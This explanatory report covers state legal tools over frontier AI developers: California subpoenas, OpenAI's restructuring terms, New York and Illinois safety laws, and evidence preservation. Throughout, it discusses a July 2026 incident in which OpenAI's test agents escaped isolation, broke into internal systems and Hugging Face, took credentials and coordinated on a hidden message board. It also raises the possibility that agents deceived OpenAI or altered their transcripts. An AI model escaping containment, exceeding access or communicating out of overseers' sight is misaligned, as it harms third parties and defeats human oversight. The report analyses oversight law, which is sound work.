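
Section 11180 of California's Government Code and the sections that follow it let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The attorney general heads the Department of Justice, so he can use these powers, without first asking a judge, to investigate possible violations of the laws his office enforces.

California's attorney general does not need proof that anyone has broken the law before he investigates. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court compared an agency's investigation to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The California Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). If a state had to prove a violation before it could see a company's records, it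 could rarely investigate conduct inside the company.

*Brovelli* also sets the test that California courts use when a company objects that a subpoena is unreasonable. The state has to show three things:

- the law authorizes the agency to make the inquiry
- the demand is not too indefinite
- the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry

California should meet the first requirement easily, because the attorney general enforces both the Unfair Competition Law and SB 53. OpenAI could argue that an internal test breaks neither law, but a judge would normally leave that question for the lawsuit. Test logs and security alerts are also plainly relevant to whether OpenAI tested safely.

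OpenAI would have more room to argue about the second requirement. A demand for every document about model safety might cover much of the company's research, and the company could fairly ask the state to specify dates, teams and types of incident. In the dispute over "the full universe of incidents," OpenAI might call the word "incident" vague, but it has already counted more than 80 losses of control, so it must have a list or some way to make one.

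A company that objects to a subpoena can refuse to comply and explain why. The state then has to petition a superior court, which orders the company to appear and defend its refusal. If the judge finds that the state issued the subpoena properly, the judge orders the company to comply, and disobeying can be contempt of court. Most disputes end earlier, when the two sides agree on which employees' files to search, what period to cover and what to hand over first.

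Facebook's case shows how long this can take. California began investigating the company's privacy practices in 2018, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. In November 2019 the state asked a San Francisco court to enforce its subpoenas, complaining that Facebook had not searched the emails of its two top executives. Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after he announced the subpoena. The lawsuit gives the state other ways to get the documents, because each side can now demand evidence from the other and ask the judge to punish a refusal. But OpenAI can also ask the judge to dismiss the claims.

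OpenAI will probably argue that its test environments and monitoring methods are trade secrets. California law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. A judge can read the material privately before deciding, and often chooses a compromise, such as letting the state see the material but keeping it out of public filings. The case for disclosure is fairly strong because only OpenAI has the full logs.

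California law also makes it a misdemeanor for an official to improperly reveal confidential business information obtained through a subpoena. The attorney general's office can use the information in court, and it can share evidence of unlawful activity with prosecutors in other states if they agree to keep it confidential. Such sharing could matter to the fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August, since most of them have less access to the company than California does.

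Attorney-client privilege gives OpenAI firmer protection. In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could not order a company to hand over its lawyer's opinion letter, even to decide whether the privilege applied. OpenAI may therefore be able to keep its outside lawyers' advice and many of their interviews secret. But a company cannot make a fact privileged by telling it to a lawyer. The privilege does not cover the logs, which existed before the lawyers became involved, and investigators can still ask employees what they saw. OpenAI also cannot withhold records on the ground that they might incriminate it, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

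### Why it matters that OpenAI began as a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general are legally responsible for checking that it does, since the public cannot easily do so. An attorney general can investigate a charity's dealings and sue directors who misuse its assets, even if no consumer has lost anything.

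OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and by late 2024 it was planning to turn that arm into a more conventional company. California's Department of Justice wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what those assets were worth. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reports that the letter quoted OpenAI's founding documents, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose".

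Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, set a precedent for making a company pay. When it moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, it gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. But money alone would not have satisfied many of OpenAI's critics, because the charity's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, benefits humanity. They thought the charity's control over the technology was worth more than a payment.

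Delaware had authority because OpenAI was incorporated there. California's claim was slightly more open to dispute, since the state where a corporation is formed usually governs its internal affairs. The *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that California could still protect OpenAI's assets, because OpenAI had built them up there and had little contact with Delaware. It cited *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), which supports the argument only indirectly, because that case let a fired chief executive use California law against a Delaware corporation and did not involve a charity. OpenAI (2025) did not address the authority of Bonta's office in its letter to him replying to critics of its plan. OpenAI negotiated with both states, so no court had to decide the question.

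Both attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about safety. In September 2025, after the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they warned that the safe deployment of AI was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). This claim was broader than consumer protection law would support. A business can usually take any risk the law allows, but a charity that exists to make AI safe for humanity arguably fails in its purpose if it takes too much risk.

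### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection setting out its own terms. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits for shareholders but also commits to a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

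The Foundation owns only about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion at the time (KPBS, 2025). Its control comes from its exclusive power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The agreements require those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Directors of an ordinary company can weigh safety against profit, and those of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two.

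Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts 20 concessions in the two states' documents and considers this duty the most important. The campaign still thought the restructuring was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI and the companies it controls handle safety when they develop and deploy models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's first chair under the agreement was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Delaware's terms entitle the chair to observe the company's board meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors.

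The committee's independence depends on who sits on it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that within a year the Foundation would need at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. Every other Foundation director can sit on both boards and so oversee decisions they helped make. In an article carried by KPBS, CalMatters reported that OpenAI did not answer its question about what would keep the Foundation independent.

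Neither attorney general sits on the committee or can direct it. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of major changes in OpenAI's governance, such as an attempt to weaken the Foundation's control, but that notice would not alert the state to a dangerous test. California can get some of this information through its ordinary powers over charities, which let the attorney general demand records and sworn answers to find out whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. For example, the attorney general could ask the Foundation what the committee knew about the alerts in June and July and whether anyone considered stopping the tests.

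California also obtained a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state. The promise probably had more to do with jobs and taxes than with safety, but because of it OpenAI cannot easily avoid California's courts by moving its headquarters.

### Do the terms cover internal tests?

The committee oversees the development of models, which must include tests such as ExploitGym, so it could have reviewed how OpenAI isolated the agents in July. It is less clear whether the committee could have stopped the test, because the only drastic step mentioned in Delaware's terms is halting a release, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype.

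The committee seems to have the power to stop research, though OpenAI could argue that the states would have included that power explicitly if they had wanted the committee to have it. The terms let the committee require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including" halting a release, and suspending a test until its isolation improves is milder than blocking a product. It would also be odd to give the committee oversight of development but no power to act until development had finished.

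The rule about what directors may consider also applies beyond releases, and would cover a board decision to resume hacking tests. But it binds directors, and most decisions about tests never reach them. OpenAI says that on-call staff handled the June alert, and that even the leaders who handled the July alert lacked full information. A state would have to argue that the directors failed to set up a way for such warnings to reach them, which is harder than showing that they made a bad decision.

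Directors' motives would be hard to prove, because board minutes rarely record that someone put profit ahead of safety. California alleges in its November lawsuit that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which is close to the conduct the restructuring agreement was supposed to prevent. But the state sued under the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, and the title of its complaint does not mention charity law. The state may have thought the escapes were easier to prove than the directors' motives. The evidence it gathers could still support a later claim under the agreement.

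### How a state could enforce the agreement

The memorandum is a contract, and no court has made it an order. If OpenAI broke it, California would have to sue and win before the company could face contempt. The state could ask a court to order OpenAI to keep its promises, for example by giving the committee information that managers had withheld. It could also sue the Foundation's directors under charity law for failing to protect the charity's purpose, and ask the court to remove them.

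California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring because OpenAI accepted their terms, so in theory either state might argue that a serious breach entitles it to challenge the restructuring itself. A judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring now that investors have put money into the new company. A threat to challenge something smaller, such as the makeup of the committee, would be more believable.

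These powers do not extend to most of OpenAI's competitors. Google, Meta and Anthropic did not begin as charities, so they have no charitable assets for a state to protect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but if its directors neglect its public purpose, Delaware law leaves it to shareholders with a large enough stake to sue them.

Bonta's dealings with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how his office can act when it has no restructuring agreement with a developer. In January 2026 it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images that its chatbot Grok had made of real people without their consent. A month later the office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta told Reuters that California had an "ongoing interest" in OpenAI's safety because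 of the restructuring, but he could not claim the same kind of interest in xAI.

He also said that he was adding technical experts to his office through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". The program could help the office use its existing legal powers more effectively, though it adds no new ones. An engineer would know which logs to ask for, while a lawyer unfamiliar with test environments might accept a few blog posts and redacted messages as an answer to a subpoena.

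## The New York and Illinois frontier AI laws

New York and Illinois copied most of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, including its thresholds for models and companies and its definition of catastrophic risk. New York added a state office that can write further rules, and Illinois added a yearly audit by an outside firm. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so neither applied to OpenAI's test in July 2026. Under the Illinois law, developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish the required framework and begin the audits.

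### New York's rewritten RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than the version that will take effect. The original bill would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said she had agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026.

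The replacement, New York Senate bill S. 8828, does not ban risky releases. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois set the same limits. Three violations could cost a company $7 million in either state, compared with $3 million in California.

The RAISE Act's penalty section does not mention injunctions, but the act leaves existing remedies in place. One of these, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. A court could therefore order a developer that kept ignoring its own framework to follow it.

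New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" ten subjects, while California and Illinois require it to describe only how the company "approaches" them. METR's guide to the three laws lists the more detailed framework as one of New York's main differences from California, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks identical. The subjects are the same, but the words "in detail" give New York an argument that California lacks. A New York official could object that phrases such as "as appropriate" and "in some cases" in OpenAI's current framework leave out the details that matter. OpenAI could then face a penalty for publishing a document that falls short of the act, even if it did everything the document promised.

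### The office in the Department of Financial Services

New York put its new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. DIGIT's first full-time employee, announced in September, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Large developers have to share the cost of running the office.

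DIGIT's most important power is to make rules. It can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider requiring additional reports or publications that would help safety and transparency. For example, it could ask for more information after an incident or require companies to send it their frameworks. Unlike California, New York could therefore respond to a new kind of problem without waiting for a new law.

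This power mostly concerns information. The act does not authorize DIGIT to approve a model, stop a test or set a standard for isolating a model. Spangler reports that Hochul has said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. Requiring one would probably take new legislation.

DIGIT would also have trouble compelling a particular company to hand over its test logs. The act grants no subpoena power. It requires each large developer to name a person to receive the state's inquiries but does not expressly require that person to answer them. The head of the department has subpoena powers under the state's financial laws, though a developer could argue that they do not extend to AI safety.

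New York's attorney general is in a stronger position because section 63(12) also authorizes subpoenas. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also investigate potential harms from AI.

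The unit will not automatically see incident reports, because companies send them to DIGIT, which only has to consider passing them to the attorney general. DIGIT can also share reports with other governments, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing so securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. That could help states such as Iowa and Alabama, which signed the August letter but have no comparable law.

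### A filing that looks like a license

Both states prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. Neither act lets officials reject a complete statement because they think a model is unsafe, so filing one is not the same as obtaining a license.

The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company has to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded one has to list only owners of at least 50 percent. Companies renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York, or sooner if the information changes materially. New York's registration portal opened on 10 November.

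The statement must also contain "all the information required by" the state office that receives it. Officials might use this phrase to request more information, such as a list of the company's unreleased models, but a developer could object that the statement's purpose under the act is to identify companies.

A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for even the smallest company the requirement covers. State officials can impose this penalty after holding their own hearing, without suing the company, but the larger penalties in both acts require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

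### When each state has to hear about an incident

Illinois and New York both require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts this with California's 15-day deadline. A developer whose staff discovered an incident on 1 March 2027, and immediately knew enough to reasonably believe that it qualified, would have to report it to all three states, even if the developer's revenue was too low for it to count as a large developer.

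| State | Who receives the developer's report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT | Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | The Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | Thursday, 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday, 16 March |

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states would require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 2 March.

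In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone it by waiting until it is certain. It might still gain time by investigating slowly, because it would then learn the facts later.

The shorter deadline could have mattered in July. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, and the internal break-in that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July had been a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after that break-in ended. Neither New York nor Illinois could have used its new law to order OpenAI to stop testing, but OpenAI would have had to explain to the state what the agents had done, which might have led it to discover their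 message board sooner.

### Would either law have covered the July intrusion?

The intrusion probably would not have been reportable in New York or Illinois if officials there interpreted their laws as California's officials do. Both states copied California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, so the best argument for reporting would again be that agents deceived OpenAI, and it would face the same objections. A faster reporting deadline does not help if a company can reasonably conclude it has nothing to report.

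The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have fit the intrusion much better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, and a critical failure of technical controls. Such an event counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that evidence, but the state would not have needed to prove deception or injury. New York dropped this broader definition when it aligned its law with California's.

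DIGIT might be able to recover some of what the state gave up by using its power over additional reporting to require companies to disclose escapes from test environments, though it can't rewrite the act's definitions. A developer could challenge such a rule in court by arguing that the legislature deliberately limited reporting to critical incidents. The Illinois act gives its agency no similar power over reporting.

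New York would also have to address where the test took place, because its act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The state could easily show this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to New Yorkers. For the unreleased prototype, it would need evidence that employees or computers in New York were involved, or perhaps that the agents had run commands on servers there.

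### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. He said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes the audit requirement as a shift from asking companies to document their safety processes to requiring them to show that those processes work as intended.

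Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm that had worked with such experts could qualify. The act does not specify whether free use of a developer's models, which METR and Redwood Research accepted for their investigation of the July intrusion, would count as a financial interest.

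The developer must then give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act. An auditor examining a test like the one in July would probably need the alerts, the records of how staff responded and any internal plan for handling incidents. The developer can protect its secrets by making auditors read the material on its premises, limiting their notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality.

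The auditor compares what the company did with what the act's section on frameworks and transparency requires. The resulting report has to include:

- whether the company substantially complied
- any material departures from the requirements, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry them out
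- the methods the auditor used and the kinds of information it reviewed
- the people who took part and how the auditor managed their conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs the report and gives it to the company. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the company can still redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general might therefore need a subpoena to read the most useful parts.

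METR points out that the audit checks whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. Suppose a company promised in its framework that staff would review every alert from a hacking test within one day. An auditor could sample the alerts and count how many were reviewed on time, without having to decide whether one day was soon enough or whether the test environment could contain the model. A company could therefore pass with a dangerous model, or fail with a harmless one because its staff had missed deadlines.

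The audit also does not directly cover the duty to report incidents to the state, which is in another section of the act. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor should examine whether staff followed that process.

### Is the audit worth its cost?

California and New York both considered requiring outside review and dropped it. CSIS reports that an early version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, and that California's legislature added it to SB 53 in July 2025 before removing it from the final text. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes New York's decision to negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Technology companies lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

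Supporters argue that publishing a safety policy has limited use if nobody outside the company can check whether it is true. *AI Audits*, a research memo on earlier state bills and the European Union's rules, argues that regular audits would also give insurers, customers and company boards evidence they could trust. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have read OpenAI's internal tests and given a signed opinion on whether the company had followed its framework. An unfavorable opinion would have given an attorney general a much better starting point for an investigation than a watchdog's reading of public documents.

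Annual audits could be expensive. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining part of one incident, and an annual audit would cover a company's whole framework. OpenAI can easily afford that, but a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold might find it a burden. A $2 million audit, for example, would take about 0.4 percent of that company's revenue. It would also cost twice the $1 million maximum penalty for skipping the audit once, although a second failure could cost the company another $3 million.

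A more serious objection is that the audit may not verify much. A vague framework makes an audit easy to pass, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and barring them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Illinois has no such board for AI auditors, and its ban on financial interests does not clearly prohibit an auditor from also consulting for the developer.

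*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weak one against the Illinois audit, which leaves those standards to the companies.

The audit's value will therefore depend on how specific the frameworks are. Illinois does not require much detail, but New York does. Most developers will probably prefer to publish one framework for all three states, and Illinois auditors would then check companies against promises written to satisfy New York.

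## The duty to preserve evidence, and the 2025 order to keep ChatGPT logs

A state can only subpoena test records that still exist. AI companies routinely delete data to save space or protect users' privacy, and usually no law stops them. But once a company has reason to expect a lawsuit, it must keep relevant evidence. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August 2026 to keep eleven categories of material, but OpenAI's duty to keep much of it had probably begun two weeks earlier.

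### When the duty begins

In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence was developed by judges in court decisions. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the duty applies once a party "should have known that the evidence may be relevant to future litigation". A letter from an attorney general mainly serves as proof that the company had notice. It does not create the duty and cannot extend it to irrelevant material.

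A court would probably find that OpenAI should have anticipated litigation by 20 July, when its staff connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Whether it should have done so in early July is less clear, because the agents had so far broken only into OpenAI's own systems and no outsider had a reason to sue. Florida could argue for an even earlier date because it had sued OpenAI on 1 June, partly over inadequate safety testing. OpenAI would reply that the lawsuit concerned ChatGPT, not research on hacking.

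Once the duty begins, a company must suspend routine deletion and issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to keep relevant material. The hold needs to reach the engineers who run automatic deletion and the employees who have the documents.

### What a federal court can do about lost data

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information in federal lawsuits. The rule does not create the duty to preserve, as Grimm (2015) explains in a summary for the Federal Judicial Center. It tells judges what they can do when a party has failed in that duty, and they work through it in order:

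1. The judge asks whether the party should have kept the information because it anticipated a lawsuit or was already in one.
2. The judge asks whether the information is gone because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. The judge asks whether the party can restore the information, or whether more discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) can replace it. If so, the rule allows no penalty.
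4. If the loss damaged the other side's ability to make its case, which lawyers call prejudice, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can presume that it was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

Suppose a company forgot to turn off a system that erased monitoring logs after 30 days, and a state could not reconstruct them. The judge could let the state tell the jury about the deletion and bar the company from arguing that the missing logs would have shown careful monitoring. But without evidence of intent, the judge could not tell the jury to assume the logs were damaging.

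This distinction dates from 2015. Before then, some federal courts let a jury assume that lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, even if the party had only been negligent. The committee that rewrote the rule was concerned that differences between courts had led companies to spend too much on keeping data, according to its commentary, which e-Discovery Team reproduces. The committee also recognized that reasonable steps to preserve data do not have to be perfect, according to JD Supra.

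Intent is hard to prove but not impossible. In 2023, a federal judge found that Google had failed to keep employees' chats while it faced antitrust lawsuits from Epic Games, dozens of states and others. Google had let employees decide whether to save their chats, and its system deleted many of the unsaved ones after 24 hours. The judge later told the jury in Epic's case that it could infer that the missing chats were unfavorable to Google.

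### State courts and criminal law

Rule 37(e) does not apply in state courts, where California and Florida are suing OpenAI, and some states penalize the careless loss of evidence more readily than the federal rule does. New York's highest court held in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that a jury may draw an unfavorable inference from negligent destruction if the other side shows that the evidence was relevant. Texas is closer to the federal rule. Under *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), Texas judges may instruct jurors on that inference only if the party meant to conceal evidence, or if its negligence left the other side with no meaningful way to present its case.

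California protects a company that loses data through the routine, good-faith operation of its computers. But a California appeals court held in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023) that this protection ends once litigation is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely, not just a remote possibility. OpenAI could not rely on this protection for logs that an automatic system erased in August 2026.

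Destroying evidence can also be a crime. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started, faces up to 20 years in prison. This law could apply to records of the July intrusion because Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI. It does not cover purely state investigations, so prosecutors in those would need a state law. In California, it is a misdemeanor to deliberately destroy something to keep it out of a trial or an authorized investigation.

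Both crimes require intent, so an engineer who erases a test server without thinking about investigators has not committed either. Congress passed the federal law in 2002, after employees of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents as an investigation approached. Prosecutors won a conviction against Andersen under an older law, but the US Supreme Court overturned it in 2005 because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

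### Why the New York Times wanted deleted chats

The best example of a court applying the preservation duty to an AI company's data is a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news organizations later joined the litigation. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles. ChatGPT's output logs, which record its answers, could show how often it does so.

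OpenAI normally keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it and then erases it within 30 days. After 30 days it also erases data from its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. In a January 2024 letter, the Times reminded OpenAI to preserve its models' output. OpenAI replied in February that keeping everything would be "inappropriate, overly burdensome, not proportional, and not feasible". According to OpenAI's (2025) filing against the later order, the Times did not object for ten months.

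The news organizations asked for a preservation order in January 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. By May she still had no clear answer, and the news organizations had given her figures suggesting that the deletions were substantial. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

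### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI argued first that the deleted chats would add nothing useful, because it already had tens of billions of others that the two sides could sample. It thought the news organizations were only guessing that people who used ChatGPT to read articles for free would delete the evidence. By its calculation, the news organizations had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data was irrelevant to their claims.

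That figure helps OpenAI less than it seems to. If the remaining 0.006 percent were all relevant, ten billion conversations would include 600,000 relevant ones. The main question was whether the deleted chats differed from those OpenAI kept. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued on 16 May, repeats her January example of a user who gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did that, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying.

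OpenAI's second objection was the burden on the company and its users. It estimated that full compliance would take months of engineering work, and warned that people who had no part in the lawsuit had trusted it with information about their health, relationships and businesses. The objection was serious, and Wang had accepted a version of it in January. But preserving a chat does not disclose it to the other side. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

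OpenAI's strongest argument concerned API data. Business customers could not select individual records for deletion, so the theory that users were deleting records to hide evidence did not apply to them. Wang kept API data in the order anyway.

### How the order narrowed and ended

At a hearing on 27 May, Wang clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. It also did not affect API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. She endorsed OpenAI's proposal to compare samples of the deleted and retained chats, but left the order in place in the meantime.

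OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright. The news organizations did not have to prove that users had done this for the court to protect the evidence.

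The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after it began. Their agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites the news organizations had named. The parties' ordinary duties under Rule 37(e) did not change.

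In January 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million of its stored conversations. According to the National Law Review, he thought the small size of the sample, the removal of personal details and the court's confidentiality rules protected users well enough. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs in March.

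### The request for sanctions

In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it had handled the logs. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order. They say OpenAI had to replace about a tenth of the 20 million conversations, partly because it had deleted the originals. They also allege that the company told the court it could not search its logs for news articles when it had already built tools that could.

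The News Plaintiffs want the judge to treat substantial copying in ChatGPT's answers as proven, bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and tell the jury about the deletions. They rely on both levels of Rule 37(e) and on the court's power to punish a party that disobeys its orders. But much of the data they complain about was compressed, not deleted. If OpenAI could decompress it at a reasonable cost, it may not be lost in the sense the rule requires.

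OpenAI replied in August that the news organizations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a chronology with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion, but the company would have little reason to include an unfavorable one.

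The dispute suggests that a company should be careful when it tells a court or a state that it cannot keep or search its data. Its engineers may already have built a suitable tool for another purpose, and a judge who learns of it later will probably trust the company less.

### Applying the rules to AI tests

OpenAI would find it harder to object to preserving test records than to preserving ChatGPT logs. Its strongest argument in the copyright case was the privacy of hundreds of millions of users, and most test transcripts don't involve users. Some contain other people's secrets, including the credentials and private code that agents took from Hugging Face. Hugging Face might reasonably want OpenAI to delete this material, but it is also evidence of what the agents took. A sensible compromise would be for OpenAI to keep one encrypted copy that its researchers could not open.

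Different test records disappear in different ways.

| Record | How a company might lose it | A reasonable step to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of what agents wrote and did | Routine deletion, or changes by the agents themselves | Copy them to storage that agents cannot reach |
| Monitoring logs and alerts | Short storage periods | Suspend deletion and save the monitor's settings |
| Short-lived test environments | The system erases each one when its test ends | Save copies of the environments involved in an incident, and the setup files for the rest |
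| Model versions | Further training replaces a version, or staff delete a dangerous one | Keep an encrypted copy of the exact version tested |
| Staff messages | Automatic deletion, or use of personal phones | Turn off deletion for everyone involved |

A million transcripts of one megabyte each would fill one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Test environments are much larger. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the improvised message board had its own 50-gigabyte environment, saving all the environments would take 60 terabytes. OpenAI could afford to store that much for one serious incident, but doing so for every test might be unreasonable.

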